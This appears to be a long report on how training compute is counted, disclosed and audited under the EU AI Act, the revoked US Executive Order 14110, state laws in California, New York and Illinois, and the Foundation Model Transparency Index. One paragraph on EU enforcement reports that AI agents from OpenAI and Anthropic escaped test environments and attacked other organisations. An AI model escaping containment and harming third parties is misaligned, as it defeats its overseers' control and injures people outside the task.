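Under the counting rules, every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so a provider cannot reduce its total by training with 8-bit numbers. If a provider merges several models into one, it must include the compute used to train each of them. However, it may leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can therefore have a low compute total even if its abilities come from a model that took a great deal of compute to train.

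The Commission uses the lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help identify general-purpose models. It normally treats a model above the threshold as general-purpose if the model can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. This test is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside the category because it can do little else.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* of April 2025. It raised this to 10²³ FLOP after deciding that some of its example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

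A model that meets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method, so the AI Office receives a compute figure for these models without having to request it.

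The 30% margin matters most near the threshold. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. An auditor might accept the estimate as compliant and still be unable to conclude that the model was below the threshold. The estimate alone would support that conclusion only if it were no more than about 7.7 × 10²⁴. A provider below the threshold must also keep counting, since later training by the same provider adds to the total.

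### Modified models and the one-third rule

A downstream company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, with its own documentation duties. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The downstream company needs the original model's training compute to apply this test, but it is unlikely to receive that figure.

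If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for an original model with systemic risk, and at a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

The substitute limit is usually stricter than the real one. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the limit for someone who modifies it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If nobody could estimate the training compute, the limit would be roughly four times lower. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model would then become a provider only because the training figure was missing.

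The rule is easy for most downstream companies to satisfy. If the triage vendor adapted its model on 64 H100s for a week at 50% utilisation, it used about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. This is below both substitute limits, which are the lowest limits the one-third rule can produce for any original model above the corresponding threshold, so the auditor can reach a conclusion from the vendor's cloud invoices without the provider's figure. If the vendor had used ten times as much compute and the original model had no systemic risk, the auditor would also need the original model's total compute, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether the vendor had become a provider.

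### Compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticised thresholds of this kind in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. A fixed threshold will go out of date because better data and algorithms let newer small models outperform older large ones, and because developers can improve a model after its main training run with comparatively little compute. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

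The Commission's examples support part of her case. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and falls below the lower threshold. Another, with 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and falls above it because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. The exclusion for distillation is a bigger problem, since a capable model could stay below 10²⁵ FLOP if its provider does not have to count the compute used to train the parent model.

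The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but defends it as the most suitable starting point at present. The April draft described benchmarks and similar tests as too immature to provide reliable criteria. Providers can also estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. On this view, the threshold identifies models that need closer examination but does not determine how dangerous they are.

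Under the Act, the Commission can exclude a model above 10²⁵ FLOP from the systemic-risk category or add one below it. A provider seeking exclusion can present benchmark results and other evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, must meet its duties while the Commission considers the case, and cannot rely on safety measures as an argument for exclusion. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also change the thresholds as technology develops.

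These corrections work better for models above the compute threshold. Their providers have a reason to submit evidence if they want to avoid the extra duties, but a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify, so the Commission has to discover a dangerous model by other means. Hooker's criticism therefore applies most strongly to using a low compute figure as reassurance. An auditor can use a verified figure to decide which legal duties apply, but needs tests of the model itself to support a conclusion about the harm it could do.

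### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and order a model's withdrawal from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that gives the AI Office a false compute figure can be fined for that alone, so an official reply carries more weight than an unverified number on a website.

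The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more plausible because 29 August was a Saturday.

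There is also some doubt about whether the first requests were binding. According to Mondaq, requests to providers of general-purpose models are legally binding, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine. But Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems that the office supervises directly, Mondaq explains, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. A provider would need to check the legal basis in its letter before treating a reply as optional.

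One group of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring. The other concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the second group. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 20 companies received requests about copyright and data, and about ten received requests about safety. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

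Neither group focused on training compute, according to Mondaq's description. Mätzler's account suggests compute still mattered indirectly, because the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose and whether they had systemic risk. Providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests, after AI agents from both companies broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations during the summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach in the case. The dispute is about whether the Act covers models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing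 itself, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said that by December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though it might delay the decision until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had asked whether the incidents affected organisations in the EU, so its jurisdiction may depend more on where the victims are than on where the chips are.

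A downstream company such as the triage vendor can complain to the AI Office if its provider withholds the documentation listed in Annex XII, and the office has opened a reporting channel for such companies. A complaint does not oblige the provider to release the compute figure, because Annex XII does not cover it. The complaint could still lead the AI Office to request the figure for itself.

The EU has postponed the vendor's own duties under Annex IV. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The triage tool would normally fall under the December 2027 date, but the later one could apply if it counts as part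 of a regulated medical device. Until the applicable date, the vendor may not have written its Annex IV documentation, and an auditor cannot treat that alone as a breach of the Act.

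## United States: a lapsed duty to report clusters, and state audit laws

The AI Office can ask a provider about the compute behind a model, but EU law does not make the provider list its data centres in advance. Between October 2023 and January 2025, a US presidential order directed the Commerce Department to find out who had the largest AI clusters, where they were and how powerful they were. Since then, the main American rules have come from the states. California and New York rely mostly on what developers publish, while Illinois will also make large developers hire an independent auditor.

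### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, so companies would have no duty to report until the department imposed one.

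The section covered two groups. The first was companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. These companies had to report:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them;
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected those;
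- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The order set thresholds that applied until the department defined its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered any cluster whose machines stood in a single data centre, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and had a combined theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

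At the H100's peak of 989 × 10¹² operations per second, reaching 10²⁰ takes about 101,000 chips. But the order did not specify a number format, and the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an owner counting 8-bit operations would have crossed the threshold with about 51,000. The order's threshold for models was ten times the EU's 10²⁵, and the largest Llama 3.1 model falls between the two.

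The order required owners to report a cluster's computing power as a rate, in operations per second. It did not list the total operations used in a training run among the things to report, although the department could have asked for that total as part of a company's "training activities". It also didn't require the type of chip, so an owner could have reported a cluster's total power without naming the hardware.

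The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

### The proposed quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence industries, sent a one-off mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. In September it proposed regular reporting instead, in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024).

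The draft would require a company to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

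BIS also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It told owners to calculate peak performance "without sparsity". Sparsity is a technique that lets chips skip zeros, and it can double the speed on a chip's data sheet. In a footnote, BIS told companies to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It did not settle which number format to use, so the twofold uncertainty about the threshold remained.

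The draft rule gave location less weight than the order did. Its introduction repeated the order's wording about the location of clusters, but the regulatory text listed only four topics for BIS's questions: training activities, control of the parameters, red-team results and other safety information. BIS could ask about other topics, so it could have requested an address, but the draft did not commit it to doing so.

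BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would have spent 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, each would have spent about 330 hours, or roughly two months' work for one person.

Opponents objected to the legal basis more than to the hours reporting would take. Some critics argued that Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to let a president supervise commercial software. BIS relied on a provision that lets the government gather information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It argued that makers of weapons and security software would soon depend on these models. That argument is reasonable for a survey but weaker for quarterly reports with no end date. The Republican Party also promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, calling it an obstacle to innovation.

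President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. The January 2024 survey was the only part of the scheme that companies had to answer.

### What the government could have checked

A cluster's total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, which are two of the four inputs to the chip-based formula. Officials could have used this total to check what a company told them about a run. Suppose a company reported one cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second and a three-month run of 10²⁷ operations. At 40% utilisation the cluster would need about 290 days for that run, so the company must have used other machines or made a mistake.

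Finding an undeclared run would have been harder. A cluster three times that size, at the same utilisation, could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for 38 runs at the reporting threshold. If its owner had declared two runs, the remaining capacity might have been used to serve customers, run small experiments or train a third large model. BIS could have asked the owner how it was used, but would have needed usage logs to check the answer.

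When a developer rented its chips, the order's two duties would have given officials two reports to compare, one from the cloud company that possessed the cluster and one from the developer that carried out the run. As with billing data, the comparison is less useful if the two companies are closely tied.

The location mattered because it would have told officials where to inspect. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony. At the site, an inspector could count racks of machines or compare the building's electricity supply with the reported power. The draft rule also covered the foreign branches of American companies, so it could have applied to their data centres abroad, although inspecting those might have required the host country's consent.

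A company could also have stayed under the cluster threshold with 90,000 H100s and, at 40% utilisation, completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. It would still have had to report the run, but if it had not, officials would have had no cluster report to make them suspicious.

All of this information was to go to the government, and neither section 4.2 nor the draft rule gave private auditors a role. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", asked for advice on how to store it, and promised to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act, which allows disclosure only if the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The auditor of the hospital's triage vendor could not have learned from BIS where the rented model ran. An auditor working for the model's provider might have persuaded the provider to share its filing. That would have been useful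 evidence, because a company has reason to be careful with figures that federal inspectors can check.

### Three state laws with one threshold

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". New York and Illinois use the same definition, and the number and phrase match the revoked order. In all three states, a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

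| | Order 14110 and draft rule | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Order revoked in January 2025, rule never final | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Compute trigger | 10²⁶ operations for a model, 10²⁰ per second for a cluster | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
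| Compute to disclose | Total power of each cluster | None | None | None |
| Chips to disclose | None named | None | None | None |
| Location to disclose | Site of each cluster | None | Head office and New York offices | Head office and Illinois offices |
| Who receives reports | Federal government | Public and state emergency office | Public and state financial regulator | Public, state emergency agency and attorney general |
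| Independent audit | None | None | None | Every year, for large developers |

Compute therefore decides who is covered, but developers do not have to disclose how much they used. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A reader can infer from the report that the developer believes the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, but not how many more.

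The absence of a report is harder to interpret, because the model may be below the threshold or the developer may have miscounted, and an outsider has no figure to check. Under the state definitions, the developer must count the compute used for later fine-tuning and other changes as well as for the original run. The definitions do not include an error margin or address synthetic training data or distillation, so they leave more room for dispute near the threshold than the Commission's guidelines do.

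California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. Revenue is fairly easy to verify for listed companies, which publish audited accounts, but training compute is hard to verify as long as nobody has to disclose it.

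An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act relied more heavily on compute. It also had a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). An auditor checking that figure would have needed chip prices, hours of use and cloud invoices. The final text replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. MultiState reports that the final Act also dropped a requirement for third-party audits.

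The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their principal place of business, their New York offices, and their main owners and contacts. The statement doesn't have to list data centres, so a provider could run a cluster of 200,000 chips upstate without reporting the cluster's location there.

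This could change without a new law. New York's statement must contain "all the information required by the office", a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois has similar wording for its emergency management agency. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's office can also make rules. It is debatable whether the office could use these powers to ask for cluster sites or FLOP totals, because the listed items concern the company's identity and ownership, and a developer could object that infrastructure is a different subject.

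The RAISE Act's only other use of location is to limit its scope to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Selling to customers there counts as deployment, so an auditor would rarely need the training cluster's address to decide whether the Act applies.

The state laws are more lenient toward the triage vendor than the EU's one-third rule. California counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The vendor's week of fine-tuning used about one five-thousandth of that amount, and its invoices are again enough to show this.

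The three states also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A false compute figure on a provider's website would break that rule only if it misled people about the risk or, for a large developer, about whether the company follows its own safety framework.

### What an Illinois auditor may demand to see

Illinois Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Campaigners had also pushed for audits in those earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

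The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have or hire people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

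The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the section of the Act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries and truthful statements. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The Act does not mention compute logs, chip inventories or data-centre addresses, so an auditor who wants them has to show that they are reasonably necessary for the audit.

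The argument is fairly strong for compute. The safety framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, and the threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations. If a developer gives the auditor a list of four such models, the auditor needs to know whether any are missing. The company may have a model that it uses only internally, or one that it trained to just below the threshold and then improved with reinforcement learning, whose compute the Act also counts toward the total. The natural evidence is a list of all large training runs with their compute totals and the logs behind them. Without it, the auditor can conclude that the developer followed its framework for the four declared models, but not that these are its only frontier models.

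An auditor who checks that a company has a procedure for counting compute, and tests it on one or two runs, would not find a run that never entered the procedure. Finding such a run is a job for compute accounting. A developer might argue that the check is still enough, because the auditor only has to describe whether the company has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls. Many auditors of ordinary companies would be satisfied with it.

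The argument about location is based on a different duty, which requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer secures the parameters of unreleased models against theft or tampering. An auditor who tests whether the developer does what the framework describes may need to know where the developer stores the parameters and who can enter the building. For a rented site, the cloud company's SOC 2 report might be enough if it names the site.

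The case for seeing hardware details is weakest for ordinary inference. The Act does not require a developer to keep customers on the same chips or to tell them when it quantises a model. The Illinois audit would rarely cover the hospital's worry that a lower-precision number format could change its triage results, unless the change in format also affected the company's assessment of catastrophic risk.

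A developer can require an auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, restrict notes and copies, and impose confidentiality. The auditor can still check compute thoroughly under these rules, for example by comparing cluster logs with a list of runs on site and reporting only whether the totals match. A ban on all notes would be a more serious obstacle, because the auditor would have trouble keeping evidence to support the conclusion.

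The Act has no procedure for settling a dispute over access. The auditor could refuse to sign, which would put pressure on the developer, because failing to have the audit done carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor could also disclose the limits on its access in the report, which must describe the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed.

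Redactions will determine how much of this the hospital sees. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, but it may remove trade secrets and material that affects security. Compute totals and addresses are obvious candidates for removal. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. If officials do hold unredacted reports, the Act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps from developers voluntarily or through a lawsuit.

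In Illinois, a private auditor may therefore examine infrastructure data in detail while the state reads a version with the figures blacked out. This will be almost the opposite of the arrangement in Biden's order, under which officials, but not outside auditors, would have held the data.

### Rules for auditors, and the White House accord

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern those who certify or audit AI. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of the models they certified some protection in injury lawsuits. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. Neither draft used a FLOP threshold or listed compute, hardware or location records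 for auditors to demand.

Rules like these can make an auditor's conclusion more trustworthy, because a dishonest auditor has something to lose, but they do not add evidence. Without seeing the training logs, an enrolled auditor can say no more about undeclared runs than an unenrolled one.

The federal government returned to audits through a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies cannot be taken to court for breaking it. A signatory may give its auditor complete compute records, but an auditor who is refused them has no law to invoke.

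Congress could require audits. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", as a sign that independent audits are under consideration beyond Illinois. A federal audit law might replace part of the Illinois regime, because Illinois will let developers comply with a designated federal law instead if that law requires equivalent audits.

### Did the law move from infrastructure to conduct?

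A federal duty to report clusters ended and a state duty to undergo audits followed, which can make American law appear to have moved from reporting infrastructure to auditing conduct. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes a related shift, from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. This is a fair account of Illinois, but it has several problems as a history of the whole country.

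Biden's order covered conduct as well as hardware. The section that required companies to report the location of their clusters also required red-team results and the steps they had taken to make their models safer. These requirements ended together in January 2025, before BIS had put its regular reports into effect. None of the three states had required companies to report clusters, so their laws did not replace hardware reporting with rules on conduct. Two of the states still rely on what developers publish, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away.

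The stronger objection is that audits of conduct still depend on information about infrastructure. An Illinois auditor has to know which models exceeded 10²⁶ operations before judging whether the developer treated them properly, and only the developer can supply the operation counts. Under Biden's order, BIS might have held an independent cluster report to compare with the developer's figures. Congress could restore that check by requiring owners of large clusters to report them to the government and letting officials confirm the totals to an auditor in confidence. The current federal proposals on chip location are instead meant to stop chips from reaching countries under export controls.

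## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what developers publish

None of the three American state laws requires developers to publish their training compute, and the figures that EU law requires go to regulators, so what the public learns depends on what companies volunteer. Since 2023, a research group centred on Stanford University has measured what companies disclose with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on 100 indicators. "Foundation model" means much the same as the EU's "general-purpose model".

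If the triage tool's provider is in the index, the hospital's auditor could find out in a few minutes which facts the provider has made public and whether it discloses less than it used to.

### How a company earns its points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the third edition of the index and came out in December 2025. The researchers contacted 23 companies in spring 2025 and asked each for a report on its flagship model that addressed every indicator. Seven sent one: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers used public documents to compile reports for six more that they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined.

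Each indicator is worth one point. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores, and many discussed them at length by email and video call. On average, each company clarified, corrected or updated 19 answers and gained almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models for businesses, gained 19 points.

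A company can gain a point during the rebuttal stage by releasing a previously unpublished fact, so rebuttals make more information public. They don't verify that information, and no one compares a FLOP total with cluster logs or an invoice at any step. An auditor who quotes a figure from one of these reports is therefore repeating the provider's own claim.

A missing point is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the index counts only public information. According to *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company's entry in the second edition from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), AI21 said its contracts did not allow it to publish how it protected the people who prepared its training data, but that it could tell customers under a confidentiality agreement. It got no point, although a customer's auditor might have been able to see all of this information.

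### Nine indicators on compute, none on the site

Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company's 2025 entry, reproduces the scoring notes and an invented example of a good answer for each indicator. Nine of the 100 concern compute:

- the compute used in the final training run, in FLOP, with the method of measurement;
- the compute used to build the model including experiments;
- how long the final run took, in calendar time and in chip-hours;
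- the type and number of chips;
- the compute provider, which can be a cloud company or the developer itself;
- the energy used;
- the carbon emitted;
- the clean water used;
- how the developer divided its compute among its teams.

The second indicator covers more than the European Commission's count, which lets providers leave out failed experiments. The difference can be large. IBM told the researchers that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for trial runs to choose the training settings.

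The Index requires developers to report numbers to only one significant figure, which is too coarse for some legal questions. A published total of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean anything from 9.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a reader could not tell whether the model was above the EU's threshold.

No indicator covers the location of the data centre. The compute provider indicator comes closest, but its example answer, "Google Cloud Platform", would fit a data centre in Iowa or Finland. The omission is a little odd, because another indicator requires developers to name the countries where the people who generate their training data work.

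Two indicators outside the compute group bear on the hospital's worry that its host has moved the model to cheaper chips. One covers the quantisation of the model in the developer's five largest distribution channels. From a good answer, the auditor would learn the number format used on those channels at the time of the report, but not the format on a smaller host or after a later change. The other, benchmarked inference, covers the time and compute the model needs for a stated task on stated hardware. Only IBM and Writer earned that point in 2025. The indicator's notes allow a developer to run the benchmark on different hardware from what serves its customers, so even a full answer may describe chips that never process the hospital's patient data.

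### Compute scores in 2025

Companies earned 26% of the available compute points on average. The table shows the percentages from Wan and colleagues as points and includes each company's total score.

| Company | Model scored | Compute points (of 9) | Total score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 | 72 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 2 | 66 |
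| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 | 31 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 1 | 39 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 1 | 26 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 | 46 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0 | 35 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 | 14 |

(The paper also prints 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but the average it reports works only with 46 and 31.)

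IBM and Writer earned 18 of the 13 companies' 30 points. Seven of the other 12 points were for naming the compute provider, which is easy for a company such as Google or Amazon that owns its data centres. DeepSeek came third because it also disclosed its chips, the length of its training run and how it split compute between teams, though others have disputed its account of its hardware.

A hospital that chose its provider by total score would learn little about how open the provider is about its infrastructure. Anthropic, for example, has the fourth-highest total but no compute points, because it earned most of its score on subjects such as usage policies and safety measures.

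The researchers compiled the reports for Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney themselves, so some of these companies' zeros might reflect public information the researchers missed. But when they ran an AI agent over the same companies' public documents, it found at most one additional item per company in the group of indicators that includes compute. OpenAI wrote its own report and also scored zero, so it chose not to disclose this information.

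### Why 37, 58 and 41 are hard to compare

The average total score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Changes in the index's method account for part of this apparent rise and fall in transparency.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information on ten companies. In 2024 they asked companies for reports instead, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each, often about compute. In 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Nine stayed the same, 36 were reworked and 55 were new. The list of companies also changed. The researchers wrote nearly half the reports themselves, and these scored about half as high as the companies' own reports, partly because an outsider cannot find what a company has never published.

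Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Comparing only these nine removes the effect of newcomers but not the effect of the harder indicators used in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page.

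Individual answers are better evidence of declining disclosure than the averages. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2024. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million hours on H100s for Llama 4 but not the number of chips, which Wan and colleagues classify as a partial regression.

Meta's new answer may be more useful to an auditor than its old one, which gave the number of chips but not the length of the run. At 40% utilisation, 7.38 million H100-hours yield about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the usual utilisation range of 20% to 60% gives between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵. Because the hours cover more than one model, each estimate is an upper limit on the pre-training compute of any one of them.

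A 2026 edition does not appear to be out yet. Wan and colleagues expect the next one to show more openness about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of it. The Act does not require providers to publish comparable information about compute, and the Code of Practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of what they document for the regulator.

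### AI21 Labs publishes its figures, then stops

AI21 Labs attributed its openness in 2024 to its business customers, who had been asking every model supplier for more transparency. Its score rose from 25 to 75 in six months. For its Jurassic-2 model it disclosed:

- 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute;
- eight weeks of development;
- 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 of Google's own chips, called TPU v4s;
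- Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as owners of the hardware;
- 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy;
- "2-300" tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

AI21 also published the model's size, 60 billion parameters, and the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, so a reader could check the FLOP total by both standard methods. Six times the parameters times the tokens comes to 4.3 × 10²³, about 70% of what AI21 reported, which is ordinary agreement. For the second method, the chips' peak speeds are roughly 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 275 trillion for the TPU, so they could have performed about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations in eight weeks. AI21's total would then mean 15% utilisation, below the usual range. Perhaps some chips worked on the run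 for only part of the time. An auditor should ask AI21 about this gap, which is visible only because AI21 published all the inputs.

In 2025 AI21 reported on a newer model, Jamba 1.6, and the same checks were no longer possible. It withheld the FLOP total and the duration. It named three types of chip and gave a total of "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. When asked for the size of the training data, it gave the number of parameters, which earned no point.

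AI21 gave the same paragraph for energy, carbon and water, saying that its cloud suppliers have sustainability and carbon offset programmes specific to their data-centre locations and linking to Google's and Amazon's pages. The researchers awarded no points. Under a concession they introduced in 2025 for developers that depend on someone else's data centre, they would have awarded the points if AI21 had stated which information its suppliers had not provided and why. A developer can therefore earn an energy or carbon point without publishing a number.

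### What the carbon range implies

A carbon figure for training normally comes from a short multiplication:

emissions = energy used by the computing equipment × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity of the electricity

The overhead is the electricity the whole building uses divided by what its computing equipment uses. A value of 1.1 means cooling, lighting and power losses add 10% to the equipment's use. Carbon intensity is the CO₂e emitted per kWh generated, and varies greatly with the mix of coal, gas, nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar power.

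AI21 did not state whether its energy figure included overhead. If the figure did include overhead, dividing the emissions by the energy gives the carbon intensity that AI21 must have assumed.

| Reading of AI21's carbon entry | Energy | Emissions | Implied intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end, as printed | 570,000 kWh | 2 tonnes | 3.5 g per kWh |
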